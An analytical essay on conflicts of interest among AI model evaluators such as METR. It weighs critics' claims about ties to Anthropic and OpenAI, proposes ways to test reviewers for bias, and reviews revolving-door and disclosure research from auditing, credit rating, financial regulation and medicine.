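Gyges argues that METR would fail the independence rules that apply to accountants. An accountant would normally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing, and Gyges says similar ties between the accountant's managers and the client's managers would also matter. On this view, METR's phrase "strong social ties" understates the problem, and METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

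Gyges is right that a boss's friendships matter, because an employee might avoid criticising people their boss likes. Most conflict rules for AI evaluators focus more on the evaluation team than on the people above it. But Gyges doesn't name a reviewer with a close personal tie to someone whose work they reviewed, or identify a finding that changed because of such a tie. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts in public. That would be a sensible way to count the ties, but it wouldn't show whether they had affected anything.

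An evaluator can have fair reasons to keep someone with a tie to a developer on a team, but those reasons don't explain why it would leave the tie out of the report. The usual reason given is that the field is too small to avoid such ties. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports AI companies and safety officials saying that the research community has always been close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to judging what models can do.

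Gyges also accuses METR of complicity because it didn't object when Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place in banks. But METR had earlier written, in a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight, and that nobody should consider GPT-4 or Claude "audited" by METR. It gave much the same warning in its evaluation of Sol. These statements came before Amodei's comparison and so don't answer it, but they make it hard to argue that METR has been posing as a regulator.

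In the most specific complaint, Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Christiano. METR replied that Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board after the investigation ended.

If METR is right, the investigator's husband did not have the seat during the investigation. But people usually discuss a board seat well before taking it, and nobody has said publicly when those discussions began. If the couple knew about them during the investigation, the investigator had a tie to OpenAI through a position her husband hoped to get, which a check of current positions could easily miss. If they didn't, the critics are objecting to something that hadn't happened yet. METR could settle most of this by publishing when OpenAI first approached Christiano and when the investigators finished their conclusions.

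The critics Curi describes also mention Benton's move from Anthropic to METR. Their complaint is reasonable if METR asks him to assess Anthropic, but much weaker otherwise.

Bak-Coleman is less interested in individuals than in the whole structure of money and careers, which he thinks the public will judge. He points to people who have held roles at several of the organisations involved, such as Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, worked for a grantmaker, and now runs Guidelight, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser at Transluce. Bak-Coleman expects evaluators to reply that their former OpenAI and Anthropic employees have sold their shares or changed their minds, and says this misses the point.

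He may be right about the public, since an evaluator can lose people's trust without publishing a wrong finding. But readers can't use an objection to the whole field to decide which findings to doubt, because it applies equally to METR's agreement that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk and to its complaint that Anthropic hadn't shown this. The replies he dismisses also matter, because someone who has sold their shares has one less reason to protect the company, even if their friends still work there.

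### Why the published record cannot settle the question

METR agreed with Anthropic's bottom line in October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026. This reveals little about whether METR is biased. If an unbiased reviewer would agree with such a claim 95% of the time and a biased one 99% of the time, the biased reviewer would be only about 1.2 times as likely to agree four times in a row. A reader who initially put the chance of bias at 50% would raise it to 54%. These percentages are invented, but the result will be similar whenever an unbiased reviewer would also be expected to agree.

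The criticisms are better evidence, though mostly against strong bias. A reviewer determined to protect Anthropic wouldn't have published six significant issues with its sabotage report, but a slightly lenient one might have left out a few others that a stricter reviewer would have included.

There is no comparison group, because nobody without ties to Anthropic reviewed the same report with the same access. The closest comparison is an internal review of the 2025 report, which Anthropic published alongside METR's review, but Anthropic employees wrote it, and their ties were much stronger. Comparing METR with other evaluators doesn't help much either. Apollo and UK AISI tested other models in other ways, so a harsher result could mean a stricter tester or a worse model.

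Readers also can't see a criticism that a reviewer left out. METR reduces this problem by showing some of its changes, although it can show only criticisms that somebody wrote down. In March 2026 it listed the two significant and six minor issues it had removed after Anthropic revised its report. METR included its original wording for each, so readers can judge whether Anthropic had dealt with them.

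METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for strong working relationships with companies had influenced some of its judgement calls. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies on safety. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither "solidly defensible" nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions.

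Leaving out a claim that an evaluator can't defend is normally good practice, but it becomes bias if the evaluator would have kept an equally weak claim that favoured the company. Readers can't tell whether METR would have done so, because they haven't seen the claims it dropped. The relationships METR describes are also those of the whole organisation, so its admission supports the critics' worry about softer findings more than it supports their explanation for them.

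### How an evaluator could test for bias

One possible test is to plant mistakes in old safety reports. Two developers, say Anthropic and OpenAI, would each give an evaluator one report and help it add ten mistakes of known seriousness, such as a miscounted survey answer or a conclusion that goes beyond the data. Some reviewers would be former Anthropic employees, and the others would have no tie to either company. Each would review both reports alone, knowing that some of the reports they work on contain planted mistakes, but not which ones.

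With planted flaws, the evaluator knows the right answer and doesn't have to rely on counting criticisms, since a longer list isn't always better. Using two reports also accounts for possible differences in the reports' difficulty and the reviewers' strictness.

Suppose the results look like this.

| Reviewers | Flaws found in Anthropic's report | Flaws found in OpenAI's report | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
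| Former Anthropic employees | 50% | 70% | −20 points |
| No tie to either company | 60% | 60% | 0 |

The former employees score 20 points lower on Anthropic's report than on the other report, while the others do equally well on both. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives −20 points, the estimated effect of the former employees' tie to Anthropic. If both groups had scored 50% on Anthropic's report and 70% on the other, the estimate would be zero, because the flaws in Anthropic's report would have been harder for both groups to find. If the former employees had done better on Anthropic's report, their knowledge would have outweighed any leniency.

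Measuring reviewers' knowledge separately from their leniency would also help. After the search, the evaluator could show every reviewer the full list of flaws and ask them to grade each as minor, significant or critical. Knowing how Anthropic works helps a reviewer find a flaw, but matters less once someone has pointed it out. If former employees found more flaws than other reviewers but graded them more leniently, the evaluator could have them search for flaws and leave the grading to colleagues.

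The difficulty is finding enough people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 20-point effect at the usual 5% significance level, with an average detection rate of about 60%, each group would have to make about 188 attempts to find a flaw in each report:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.2² ≈ 188

With ten flaws in each report, the comparison would need 19 former Anthropic employees and 19 reviewers without ties. The number would actually be higher, because someone who misses one flaw is more likely to miss the next. METR has about 25 technical staff, and only two people are publicly known to have moved from Anthropic to an evaluator. Several evaluators would have to pool their staff or recruit former Anthropic employees who now work elsewhere.

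The test would also provide little evidence about reviewers who hope for a job at a developer, because an evaluator can't randomly assign that hope and reviewers who have it may not admit it. Reviewers also have less reason to please a developer when their work won't be published, so a reassuring result might not apply to real reports.

A cheaper method would use real assessments. Before a team met to discuss a developer's report, each member would record their grades in a sealed file. If the developer agreed, a recused researcher could also grade the report, but those grades wouldn't count and the team wouldn't see them. After a few years, the evaluator could check whether people with ties to the developer had graded more leniently than colleagues who read the same material, and whether published grades tended to be more lenient than the team's initial private ones. If someone later took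 a job with the developer, the evaluator would already have their grades from the months before the move.

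## What happened when auditors, rating analysts and bank examiners joined the firms they judged?

METR has published too few reviews to show whether hoping for a job makes an evaluator lenient. Researchers in finance have had much more data, because they could match audits, credit ratings and court cases with the later careers of the people responsible. Some found that people who left for industry had done their old jobs at least as well as the colleagues who stayed. Others found that leavers had been more lenient toward the firm that later hired them, and one study found both.

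### Auditors who became their clients' executives

If an auditor leaves to run the finances of a company she audited, her old colleagues have to check accounts she now helps prepare. They may trust her too much, and she knows which figures they tend to examine. A former AI evaluator who answers her old team's questions on a developer's behalf is in much the same position.

Researchers often look for signs of harm in a company's accruals, the income and costs it records before or after the money changes hands. Accruals depend partly on managers' estimates, such as how many customers will never pay, so managers can use them to make profits look better. Researchers predict a company's normal accruals from facts such as its sales and equipment, and call the rest abnormal. An honest company can have abnormal accruals in an unusual year, so they are only a rough sign of manipulation.

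Menon and Williams (2004), in *Former audit partners and abnormal accruals*, examined accounts for 1998 and 1999. Companies with a former partner of their current audit firm as an officer or director had larger abnormal accruals than other companies, including ones that had performed similarly. They also narrowly met analysts' profit forecasts more often than expected and narrowly missed them less often, as would happen if someone had adjusted the figures. But a company that already wanted leeway in its accounts might seek out a former auditor, so the hire could be a result of that wish rather than the cause of these patterns.

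*Audit quality and executive officers' affiliations with CPA firms* (Lennox, 2005) found that companies were more likely to get a clean audit opinion if one of their executives had worked for the audit firm. In 71.3% of these cases the auditor had joined the client, and in the rest the company had hired an executive's old firm. Executives with such a tie were also less likely than others to leave after a clean opinion, which Lennox took as a sign that companies valued the tie more once they had the opinion. The extra clean opinions may still have been correct, because former auditors are probably good at preparing accounts.

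Marshall Geiger, an accounting professor, has reported conflicting results. In December 2002 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, was writing rules to restrict these moves. Geiger (2002) sent it a research paper and wrote that companies hiring finance staff from their current auditor had larger abnormal accruals, which supported a restriction. *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Management* (Geiger, North and O'Connell, 2005) later reported that accruals were no greater just before or after such a hire than in three comparison groups. The 2002 results were based on the size of abnormal accruals in either direction, while the 2005 paper concentrated on increases around the hire. This may explain some of the difference, in which case the answer depends a good deal on how accruals are measured.

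Geiger, Lennox and North (2007), in *The hiring of accounting and finance officers from audit firms*, looked at how investors reacted to such appointments. Only 6.1% of the accounting and finance officers whom companies appointed between 1985 and 2002 came directly from the company's auditor. Share prices responded better to these appointments than to others, mainly at smaller companies. That isn't very reassuring by itself, since shareholders might welcome somebody who can get doubtful accounts past an auditor. The companies' later records are better evidence, and they showed no link between these appointments and abnormal accruals or SEC enforcement over accounting. But such enforcement is rare, so a modest increase among a small group of companies would be easy to miss.

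The effect of a move also depends on the new job. *Affiliated Former Partners on the Audit Committee* (Christensen, Omer and colleagues, 2019) studied former audit partners who joined the board committee that hires and oversees a company's auditor, using clients of the four largest audit firms between 2004 and 2012. Companies with a former partner of their own auditor on the committee were less likely to have to correct their accounts later, paid 3.0% less for the audit, and were less likely to dismiss the partner's old firm. Unlike a finance chief, who wants the auditor to accept her figures, a committee member is responsible for making sure they are checked. This suggests that a former evaluator on a developer's safety committee might do more good than one who defends its models to her old colleagues. Christensen disclosed support from the foundation of Deloitte, one of the four audit firms.

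### Rating analysts who joined the firms they rated

Credit rating agencies grade the risk that a borrower won't repay. They usually charge the borrower or the bank selling the debt, much as Apollo charges developers, and these borrowers and banks often hire the agencies' analysts.

Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, compared analysts' ratings of their future employers with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. If a company had become safer, the other agencies should have noticed too. Analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs but did not inflate their ratings of other companies, so general leniency does not explain the result. The inflated ratings also became less informative when judged against market measures of the companies' credit quality.

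This is some of the strongest evidence of bias in any of these professions, but it doesn't prove that analysts traded inflated ratings for jobs. An analyst who sincerely thinks too well of a company may also be keener to work there. Either way, an inflated rating can mislead investors who rely on it.

A company can also benefit from former analysts after hiring them. *Revolving Rating Analysts and Ratings of Mortgage-Backed and Asset-Backed Securities* (Jiang, Wang and Wang, 2018) used LinkedIn profiles to find former rating analysts at companies that bundle loans into securities. A company's new securities were more likely to have inflated ratings when it employed more of these analysts. The effect was larger for complex deals and for senior analysts, which suggests that the analysts knew how to design securities to get high ratings. Investors did not detect the inflation, at least for top-rated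 securities. Companies that wanted inflated ratings may have hired more analysts for that reason, so the analysts may not account for the whole effect.

Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, reached a more favourable conclusion about people who were about to leave. She linked the careers of 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's to 24,406 ratings of bundled loans and similar securities from 2000 to 2009. Of these analysts, 27% later joined a prestigious investment bank that sold securities rated by Moody's, and 13% joined one whose deals they had rated themselves.

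Kempf measured each analyst's accuracy using a separate Moody's team's later corrections to ratings that had proved too high or too low. She compared analysts who rated the same type of product at the same time, so that harder work didn't count against anyone. Analysts whose accuracy was one standard deviation better were 5.5 percentage points more likely to get a job at one of these banks. The average chance in a given period was about 7%, so this was an increase of 78%. The link also held when she measured accuracy by investors' actual losses.

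Kempf tested whether the prospect of a bank job made analysts more accurate or banks were just hiring talented people. She looked at periods when demand for investment bankers jumped, and at periods after colleagues who had started in the same year but rated other securities left for banks. Both are signs that an analyst's own chances have improved through nothing she did. Kempf estimated that when an analyst's chance of a bank job rose by one standard deviation, her accuracy improved by 38% to 44%. The second method assumes that a colleague's departure affects an analyst only through her job prospects, which may not be quite true.

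But Kempf also found favouritism. In general, optimistic ratings didn't improve an analyst's chances of being hired, but a bank was more likely to hire an analyst who had been optimistic about its own deal. ProMarket reports that, in Kempf's results, analysts became worse at rating their future employers' securities during their last year at Moody's.

Her comparison is also limited because all 245 analysts worked for Moody's, in years when rating agencies badly overrated this kind of security. An analyst could be more accurate than her colleagues and still be much too generous. Comparing the analysts with one another would not reveal whether pressure to keep clients had made them all lenient. Similarly, comparing METR's staff with one another could not reveal the effect of METR's need for good relations with developers.

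### Lawyers, bank examiners and other officials

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 accounting cases between 1990 and 2007. By the end, 31% had left for private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the case also led to criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive personally.

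In cases with damages, SEC lawyers who left for law firms had obtained more money than their colleagues, but their cases were no more or less likely to involve criminal proceedings or a charge against the chief executive. Those who joined firms specialising in SEC cases had been tougher on all three measures. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile of specialisation, rather than a typical one, was associated with 28% higher damages and with increases of about 7% in the likelihood of criminal proceedings and of a charge against the chief executive. Some outcomes showed signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington and those who joined firms with many former SEC staff, where contacts may have mattered more.

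These lawyers mostly did not go to work for the companies they had prosecuted. A firm that defends companies against the SEC has an obvious reason to hire a tough former opponent. The study also covers only cases that the SEC took to court. Michael Smallberg, of a watchdog group that had catalogued SEC staff moves, told The New York Times that contacts between current and former employees often happened long before litigation. A lawyer who wanted to do a favour could have let an investigation drop, and the SEC doesn't release data on people it investigated but never charged. Researchers who study AI evaluators similarly lack data on criticisms that a reviewer left out.

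The evidence on bank examiners is weaker. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected online CVs of 34,064 people who had worked for American bank regulators. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was strict, the opposite of what would be expected if banks rewarded leniency with jobs. But banks facing strict enforcement may want anyone who understands the rules, even someone who had been lenient. The study compares states and years, not the treatment of particular banks, so it could miss an examiner who went easy on one bank and then joined it. Lucca and colleagues called the test "naïve to some extent".

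Their data also show that regulators found it harder to keep staff. About 88% of those who started in bank regulation in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. More educated staff left sooner.

A newer study, *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023), did find leniency. It used payroll records covering 22 million people who had worked for the American government. Employees who earn at least a certain salary may not contact their former agency for a year after they leave, a ban that also applies to CAISI's senior staff. In 33 agencies, unusually many employees earned just below that salary. The researchers estimated that 49% of staff at these agencies were responding to the threshold, giving up an average of $6,400 in pay to stay under it.

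The SEC's staff were exempt from this ban until 2013. Their salaries began to cluster below the threshold only after the exemption ended, which makes the clustering hard to explain as an accident of pay scales. Once the ban applied, SEC lawyers paid above the threshold brought more enforcement actions, which suggests that the prospect of outside jobs had been holding them back.

That result and the seemingly contradictory one from deHaan and colleagues at the same agency could both be right if law firms paid for skill and contacts, and lawyers who hoped to sell their contacts were reluctant to make enemies. A ban on contact reduces the value of a former official's contacts much more than the value of her skill, because she can still advise behind the scenes. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) found that senior regulators whose careers crossed between government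 and industry enforced the rules more strictly than their peers, though such people may be more energetic to begin with.

Other officials have been more lenient to future employers. Tabakovic and Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Tenekedjieva found that state insurance commissioners who later joined the industry had supervised insurers' finances more leniently. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) describes both studies and concludes that earlier research hasn't settled whether firms mostly reward officials for favours or for knowledge.

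Officials sometimes favor a company in exchange for a job. Emery and Faccio recount the case of Darleen Druyun, a senior US Air Force official who was sentenced to nine months in jail for inflating the price of an aircraft lease with Boeing, her future employer. Their own study of people in top jobs at 12,869 companies gives less clear evidence of such deals. A company's chance of winning a contract from an agency rose by between 74% and 87% after it appointed someone who had left that agency in the past two years. The chance was also higher in the year before the appointment, which could reflect a deal, but the company may have hired the official to help carry out work it had already won.

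Hiring a former regulator may also make a company safer. Emery and Faccio cite work by Shive and Forster showing that financial firms took less risk after such hires, partly because they put more effort into managing it. Shive and Forster's *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017) reports that the firms' share prices rose by an average of 0.6% relative to their industry on the day the hire was announced. Evaluators who join a developer to improve its safety would presumably hope to reduce risk in a similar way.

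Less research exists on moves in the other direction, like Benton's from Anthropic to METR. In a smaller set of 195 pairings of lawyers and cases, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and the rest. At the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting, Gormley reported in 1979 that commissioners from the industry were more likely to favour it, but Cohen found in 1986 that their background mattered little. None of this suggests that a former job reliably makes someone lenient.

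### Why the studies disagree

Kempf noted in her 2017 draft of *The Job Rating Game* that findings tend to depend on whether researchers looked at how people treated the firm that later hired them or at their work as a whole.

| Study | People studied | Focus | Leniency found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornaggia and colleagues | Rating analysts | Next employer | Yes |
| Tabakovic and Wollmann | Patent examiners | Next employer | Yes |
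| Geiger and colleagues (2005) | Auditors | Next employer | No |
| Kempf | Rating analysts | Both | Only towards the next employer |
| deHaan and colleagues | SEC lawyers | All their cases | Mostly no |
| Lucca and colleagues | Bank regulators | All enforcement | No |
| Kalmenovitz and colleagues | Federal officials | All enforcement and rules | Yes |

A bank that has never dealt with an analyst gains nothing from her past generosity to its competitors and can judge her only by her record, so it has a reason to hire the most accurate person. But a bank whose deal she is rating now gains directly from a high rating. An analyst could therefore be careful with almost everything she rated and generous once, just before she left, and that one favour would barely affect her average accuracy over several years.

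Whether analysts have more incentive to be accurate or to please the banks they rate depends on who hires them. In Kempf's data, analysts were almost four times as likely to get a job soon at a bank whose products they were not rating as at one whose products they were. Their job prospects therefore depended mostly on their general reputation, and Kempf concluded that the incentive to be accurate was probably stronger.

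In her model, this helpful incentive is strongest when an analyst has roughly even odds of getting a job, because extra effort then changes her chance most. An analyst works harder as long as that change, multiplied by what the job is worth to her, outweighs the burden of the extra effort. At the 7% rate in Kempf's data, more hiring strengthens the incentive. If nearly all analysts could get a job anyway, more hiring would weaken it, because they wouldn't need a good record.

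Two rows of the table don't fit Kempf's explanation. The 2005 study by Geiger and colleagues looked at the companies that hired the auditors and found no harm, although its measure was rough. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found leniency across officials' work. Perhaps an official who writes rules for a whole industry can please every future employer at once, which a rating analyst can't do.

### The rules these professions adopted

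The Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law in 2002, after a run of accounting scandals. Enron and Waste Management, both involved in scandals of that period, had hired people from their auditors, according to an article published by the Cato Institute. Section 206 of the Act created a one-year cooling-off period. An audit firm can't audit a company whose chief executive, finance chief or controller worked on the company's audit for that firm in the year before the new audit begins. The executive can keep the job, but the firm loses the client, so both the firm and the company have a reason to prevent the move.

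According to Christensen and colleagues, the SEC's version of the rule also covers seats on the audit committee, and American stock exchanges require a three-year gap before a former auditor counts as an independent director.

Geiger, Lennox and North wrote that the Act had eliminated direct hiring of this kind, perhaps unnecessarily. Christensen and colleagues cite later research suggesting that former auditors in management have been less of a concern since 2002. But the Act also changed much else about auditing, so this can't be attributed to section 206 alone. Christensen and colleagues also warn that making former partners wait before joining audit committees could delay the improvements they found.

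Rating agencies have a different rule. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, an analyst can join a company she helped to rate, but the agency must then carry out a look-back review. It re-examines her ratings from the previous year and revises any that a conflict of interest influenced. Agencies must also disclose these moves. Kempf's sample ends in 2009, so it can't show whether the reviews made analysts more careful. But Cornaggia and colleagues used the disclosures to find the inflated ratings, so publishing the moves at least let outsiders look for a pattern.

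A look-back review can catch a favour even if nobody knew about the job talks at the time. But it works only if the agency is willing to find fault with its own published work and the reviewer takes a fresh look at a rating that colleagues have already approved.

Since 2005, American law has barred senior bank examiners from taking pay from a bank they examined, or from its parent company, for a year after they leave the job. The bar applies to anyone who was a senior examiner of the bank for at least two of her last twelve months in the job, but she can join a competitor straight away. Kempf's results support a narrow bar like this over a general ban on joining the industry. It covers the employer an examiner has most reason to please and leaves her free to impress the others. Lucca and colleagues' study can't show whether the bar works, because it doesn't track who examined which bank.

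Enforcement rose among SEC lawyers newly subject to the one-year ban, which is the best evidence that a cooling-off rule changes behaviour. Emery and Faccio also report that insurance commissioners supervised more strictly in states that restricted their later jobs. The overall effects may be small. Kalmenovitz and colleagues used a model to estimate that lengthening the federal ban from one year to two would reduce leniency by 0.5% and the supply of recruits by 0.13%. They estimated that abolishing it would increase leniency by 1.7% and recruitment by 0.2%.

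These numbers are small partly because employees can avoid the ban by staying below the salary threshold, and a longer ban would give them more reason to do so. Governments have still tried longer bans. The Congressional Research Service's *Post-Employment, “Revolving Door,” Laws for Federal Personnel* (2012) describes a two-year ban that then applied to senior political appointees.

Emery and Faccio's results give little support for a two-year cooling-off period. Officials who had been out of an agency for more than two years gave companies no advantage in winning contracts, but half of those officials had been away for 14 years or more. Their knowledge and contacts had surely faded by then, so the result is weak evidence about someone who left two and a half years ago.

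### How far the comparison with AI evaluation holds

Kempf's most reassuring result may not carry over to AI. The analysts she studied could impress many banks that they weren't rating, but there are only a few frontier developers, and METR has assessed models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. A researcher who has assessed both companies' models has few other frontier developers to impress, so a company that might hire her for her skill is quite likely to be one she could also favour in her assessments.

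Confidentiality also limits who can see how good an AI evaluator is. Any bank could look up a Moody's rating and check whether Moody's had later corrected it, whereas an evaluator's cleverest question to Anthropic may be known only to Anthropic and her own team. Other developers can read the published report, but it often doesn't reveal who contributed what. It is therefore harder for her to build a reputation across the industry, and the opinion of the developer she assesses matters more.

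The mortgage-securities study applies better to AI evaluation. Companies seem to have gained from knowing how analysts rated a deal, and a developer could similarly gain from knowing how an evaluator builds its tests. In both cases, the company can benefit without a favour from anyone still working as an analyst or evaluator. The auditing studies are relevant for a similar reason, since they concern reviews in which people on the two sides already know each other.

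Bias would be much harder to measure among AI evaluators. Kempf had about 100 ratings per analyst, all on a common scale, and could compare them with later corrections and losses. An AI evaluator might work on a few reports a year, covering different models with different levels of access. METR's judgement that a model posed very little risk of catastrophe could have been badly wrong even though no catastrophe followed. Kempf made the related point that researchers can link lawyers and bank examiners to their decisions, but don't know how harsh the right decisions would have been.

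Researchers can check some of an evaluator's work, such as the vulnerabilities she reports and her tests of public models. They could use the results to track each evaluator's accuracy over time, but they would learn little about how evaluators weigh confidential evidence.

AI assessments also rarely come with a second opinion for comparison. Cornaggia and colleagues could detect inflated ratings because other agencies had rated the same companies. OpenAI has given four assessors access but has mostly had them assess different things, so a lenient assessment from one might not stand out against the others.

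The daily work of embedded evaluators is probably most like that of bank examiners. Both see confidential material, deal with the same staff for months and watch for problems before they become public. But a bank can't refuse to let its examiners in, and the evidence about what examiners do for future employers is among the weakest in this research.

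## Does disclosing a conflict help readers judge a finding?

Disclosing a conflict of interest could help readers trust a finding as much as it deserves. It could also make evaluators behave better, because they know others will see the tie. Experiments provide little evidence that disclosure helps readers, who often correct for a known conflict badly or not at all. The evidence that it improves evaluators' behavior is mixed but more encouraging, mainly because people turn down some conflicts they would have to disclose.

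Evaluators such as METR rely on disclosure for the conflicts they can't remove. No published experiment seems to have tested how disclosure affects trust in an AI evaluation, so the evidence comes mostly from studies of students and doctors. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites polling in which Americans preferred independent experts to companies' own assessments of AI and to government testing. The polling doesn't show how they would react if they learned that one of the experts had a job interview at the company.

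### The coin-jar experiment

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) argued that disclosure can make advice worse. They had 147 students estimate the value of coins in six jars. Cain describes the experiment in full in a dissertation of the same title.

Some students were advisers, who examined each jar closely, knew it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. The others were estimators, who read one adviser's suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and made their own guess. A reader of an AI evaluation is in much the same position as an estimator, because the evaluator has examined the model far more closely than the reader has.

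Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, and 50 cents less for each further 50 cents of error. One group of advisers was paid on the same scale, so their interests matched the estimators'. Two other groups earned more when the estimator guessed too high, up to $5.50 for an overestimate of more than $5. Estimators paired with one of these two groups learned how their adviser was paid from a note in large bold type under the suggestion, while those paired with the other didn't know.

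| Average | Interests matched | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Gap between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' average suggestion by $4.00. Estimators became warier, but they discounted the suggestions by only about $2.50 more, which was not enough to cancel the extra exaggeration. The advisers knew they were exaggerating. Each also gave a private estimate, with a bonus for accuracy, and their suggestions exceeded these estimates by $3.32 without disclosure and $7.10 with it.

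The increases in exaggeration and in estimators' errors were statistically significant, but the increase in wariness was not, and the fall in earnings narrowly missed significance. The experiment was also flawed, as Cain acknowledged, because students tended to undervalue the jars, so exaggerated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly the jars' true average of $18.16, but only because guesses that were too high cancelled out those that were too low.

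A second experiment avoided this problem by using local house prices, which people judged more accurately. It had 261 participants, and each estimator kept the same adviser for four houses. Advisers who had to write out their conflict by hand suggested prices $51,562 above their private estimates, compared with $31,351 for those who did not disclose it. Estimators discounted the advice significantly more after disclosure, but still earned over a third less per house.

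Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined two explanations for why disclosing a conflict might make advice more biased. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the other person to discount what they say, or they may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. The second seems more relevant to AI evaluators. A tester might feel less need to recheck a lenient judgement if she knows the report will mention her tie to the developer.

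Sunita Sah, who studies conflicts of interest at Cornell University, later repeated the house-price experiment. FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that advisers again gave more biased advice after disclosure. But Sah found that disclosure had little or no effect on estimators' guesses, accuracy or wariness, and noted that the 2011 research had found much the same. There is therefore stronger evidence that disclosure makes advice more biased than that it harms the people receiving the advice.

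### When disclosure makes people more careful

Students who play advisers for an hour in an experiment have no professional standards to live up to. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure made people more aware of what others expected of them. This reduced bias where they were expected to put clients first and increased it where they were expected to look after themselves. Firstlinks, an Australian investment newsletter, reports Sah's view that experts with long professional training tend to give less biased advice when they disclose a conflict.

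AI evaluators are probably more like those experts than like the students. They are skilled researchers, and their employers publicly promise independence. But their profession is only a few years old, and they have had little time to agree on what someone with a job offer from a developer should do.

Cain and Banker (2020) are more pessimistic, arguing in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in experiments where it is unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. A tester who stops elicitation a day early usually believes she has done enough, so a reminder to be honest may not change her decision.

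The best evidence that disclosure improves advisers' behaviour comes from an experiment in which they could refuse the conflict. Medical Xpress (2014) reports that 63% of advisers chose pay that created a conflict when they wouldn't have to disclose it, compared with 33% when they would. Advice in the disclosure group was also less biased overall. When the same researchers did not let advisers refuse the conflict, disclosure made the advice more biased, as in the coin-jar experiment.

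A tester at an evaluator can sell her shares in a developer, if the developer allows it, or postpone a job interview there until the report is out, but she can't undo a past job or a friendship. A disclosure rule should therefore do more to discourage shareholdings and badly timed interviews than to help with old loyalties. It can deter her only if she knows before the work starts that readers will learn about the tie.

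People may also avoid disclosure while keeping the conflict. Cain found that a disclosure requirement can lead advisers to avoid the technical conditions that trigger it, even when doing so leaves them somewhat worse off. If an evaluator's form covered only formal interviews, Mara, the hypothetical researcher, could discuss the Northlake job over dinner without having to disclose it.

Colleagues who decide what needs disclosing may not be neutral either. In an experiment modelled on American rules for publicly funded research, Bruton and Sacco found that people reviewing others' financial disclosures tended to be influenced by their own or their institution's interests. Similarly, an evaluator short of testers has an interest in deciding that Mara's tie is harmless.

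### What doctors did with disclosed funding

Doctors have to decide how far to trust research funded by drug companies, which often comes with a disclosure statement. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) tested how American specialists in internal medicine use these statements. Science-Based Medicine, a blog by doctors, quotes their methods and results at length.

The researchers made up three drugs and wrote 27 summaries of trials, varying the drug, the trial's rigour, and the funding details. Each summary either had no funding statement, named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government funder, or named a drug company with financial ties to the lead author. Each of 269 doctors read three summaries, each with a different level of rigour and different funding details.

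The doctors could tell strong trials from weak ones, but whatever the trial's design, they thought less of it when a company had paid for it. Compared with no funding statement, a disclosure of company funding lowered the odds that a doctor would rate a trial as highly rigorous by 37% (95% confidence interval 13% to 54%). If half the doctors would have given a trial that rating without the disclosure, about 39% would have done so with it. The disclosure also lowered the odds of having confidence in the results by 29% and of being willing to prescribe the drug by 32%. Doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug after a company-funded trial as after an NIH-funded one.

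Two later experiments found no such effect. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (2019), Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues sent 395 Dutch psychiatrists a summary of an invented drug trial. Those who read that a company had funded the trial, and that one author was the company's consultant, rated its credibility at an average of 4.64 out of 10. The rest gave it 4.76, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet the psychiatrists afterwards agreed strongly, averaging 8 out of 10, that a drug company can influence a study's results.

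In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) gave 354 French family doctors summaries drawn from 75 real trials. Some summaries listed which authors worked for the company and which had other ties to it. Listing these ties lowered the doctors' confidence by 0.4 points out of 10, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the researchers had planned only to detect a large effect and couldn't rule out a fall of up to 1.3 points.

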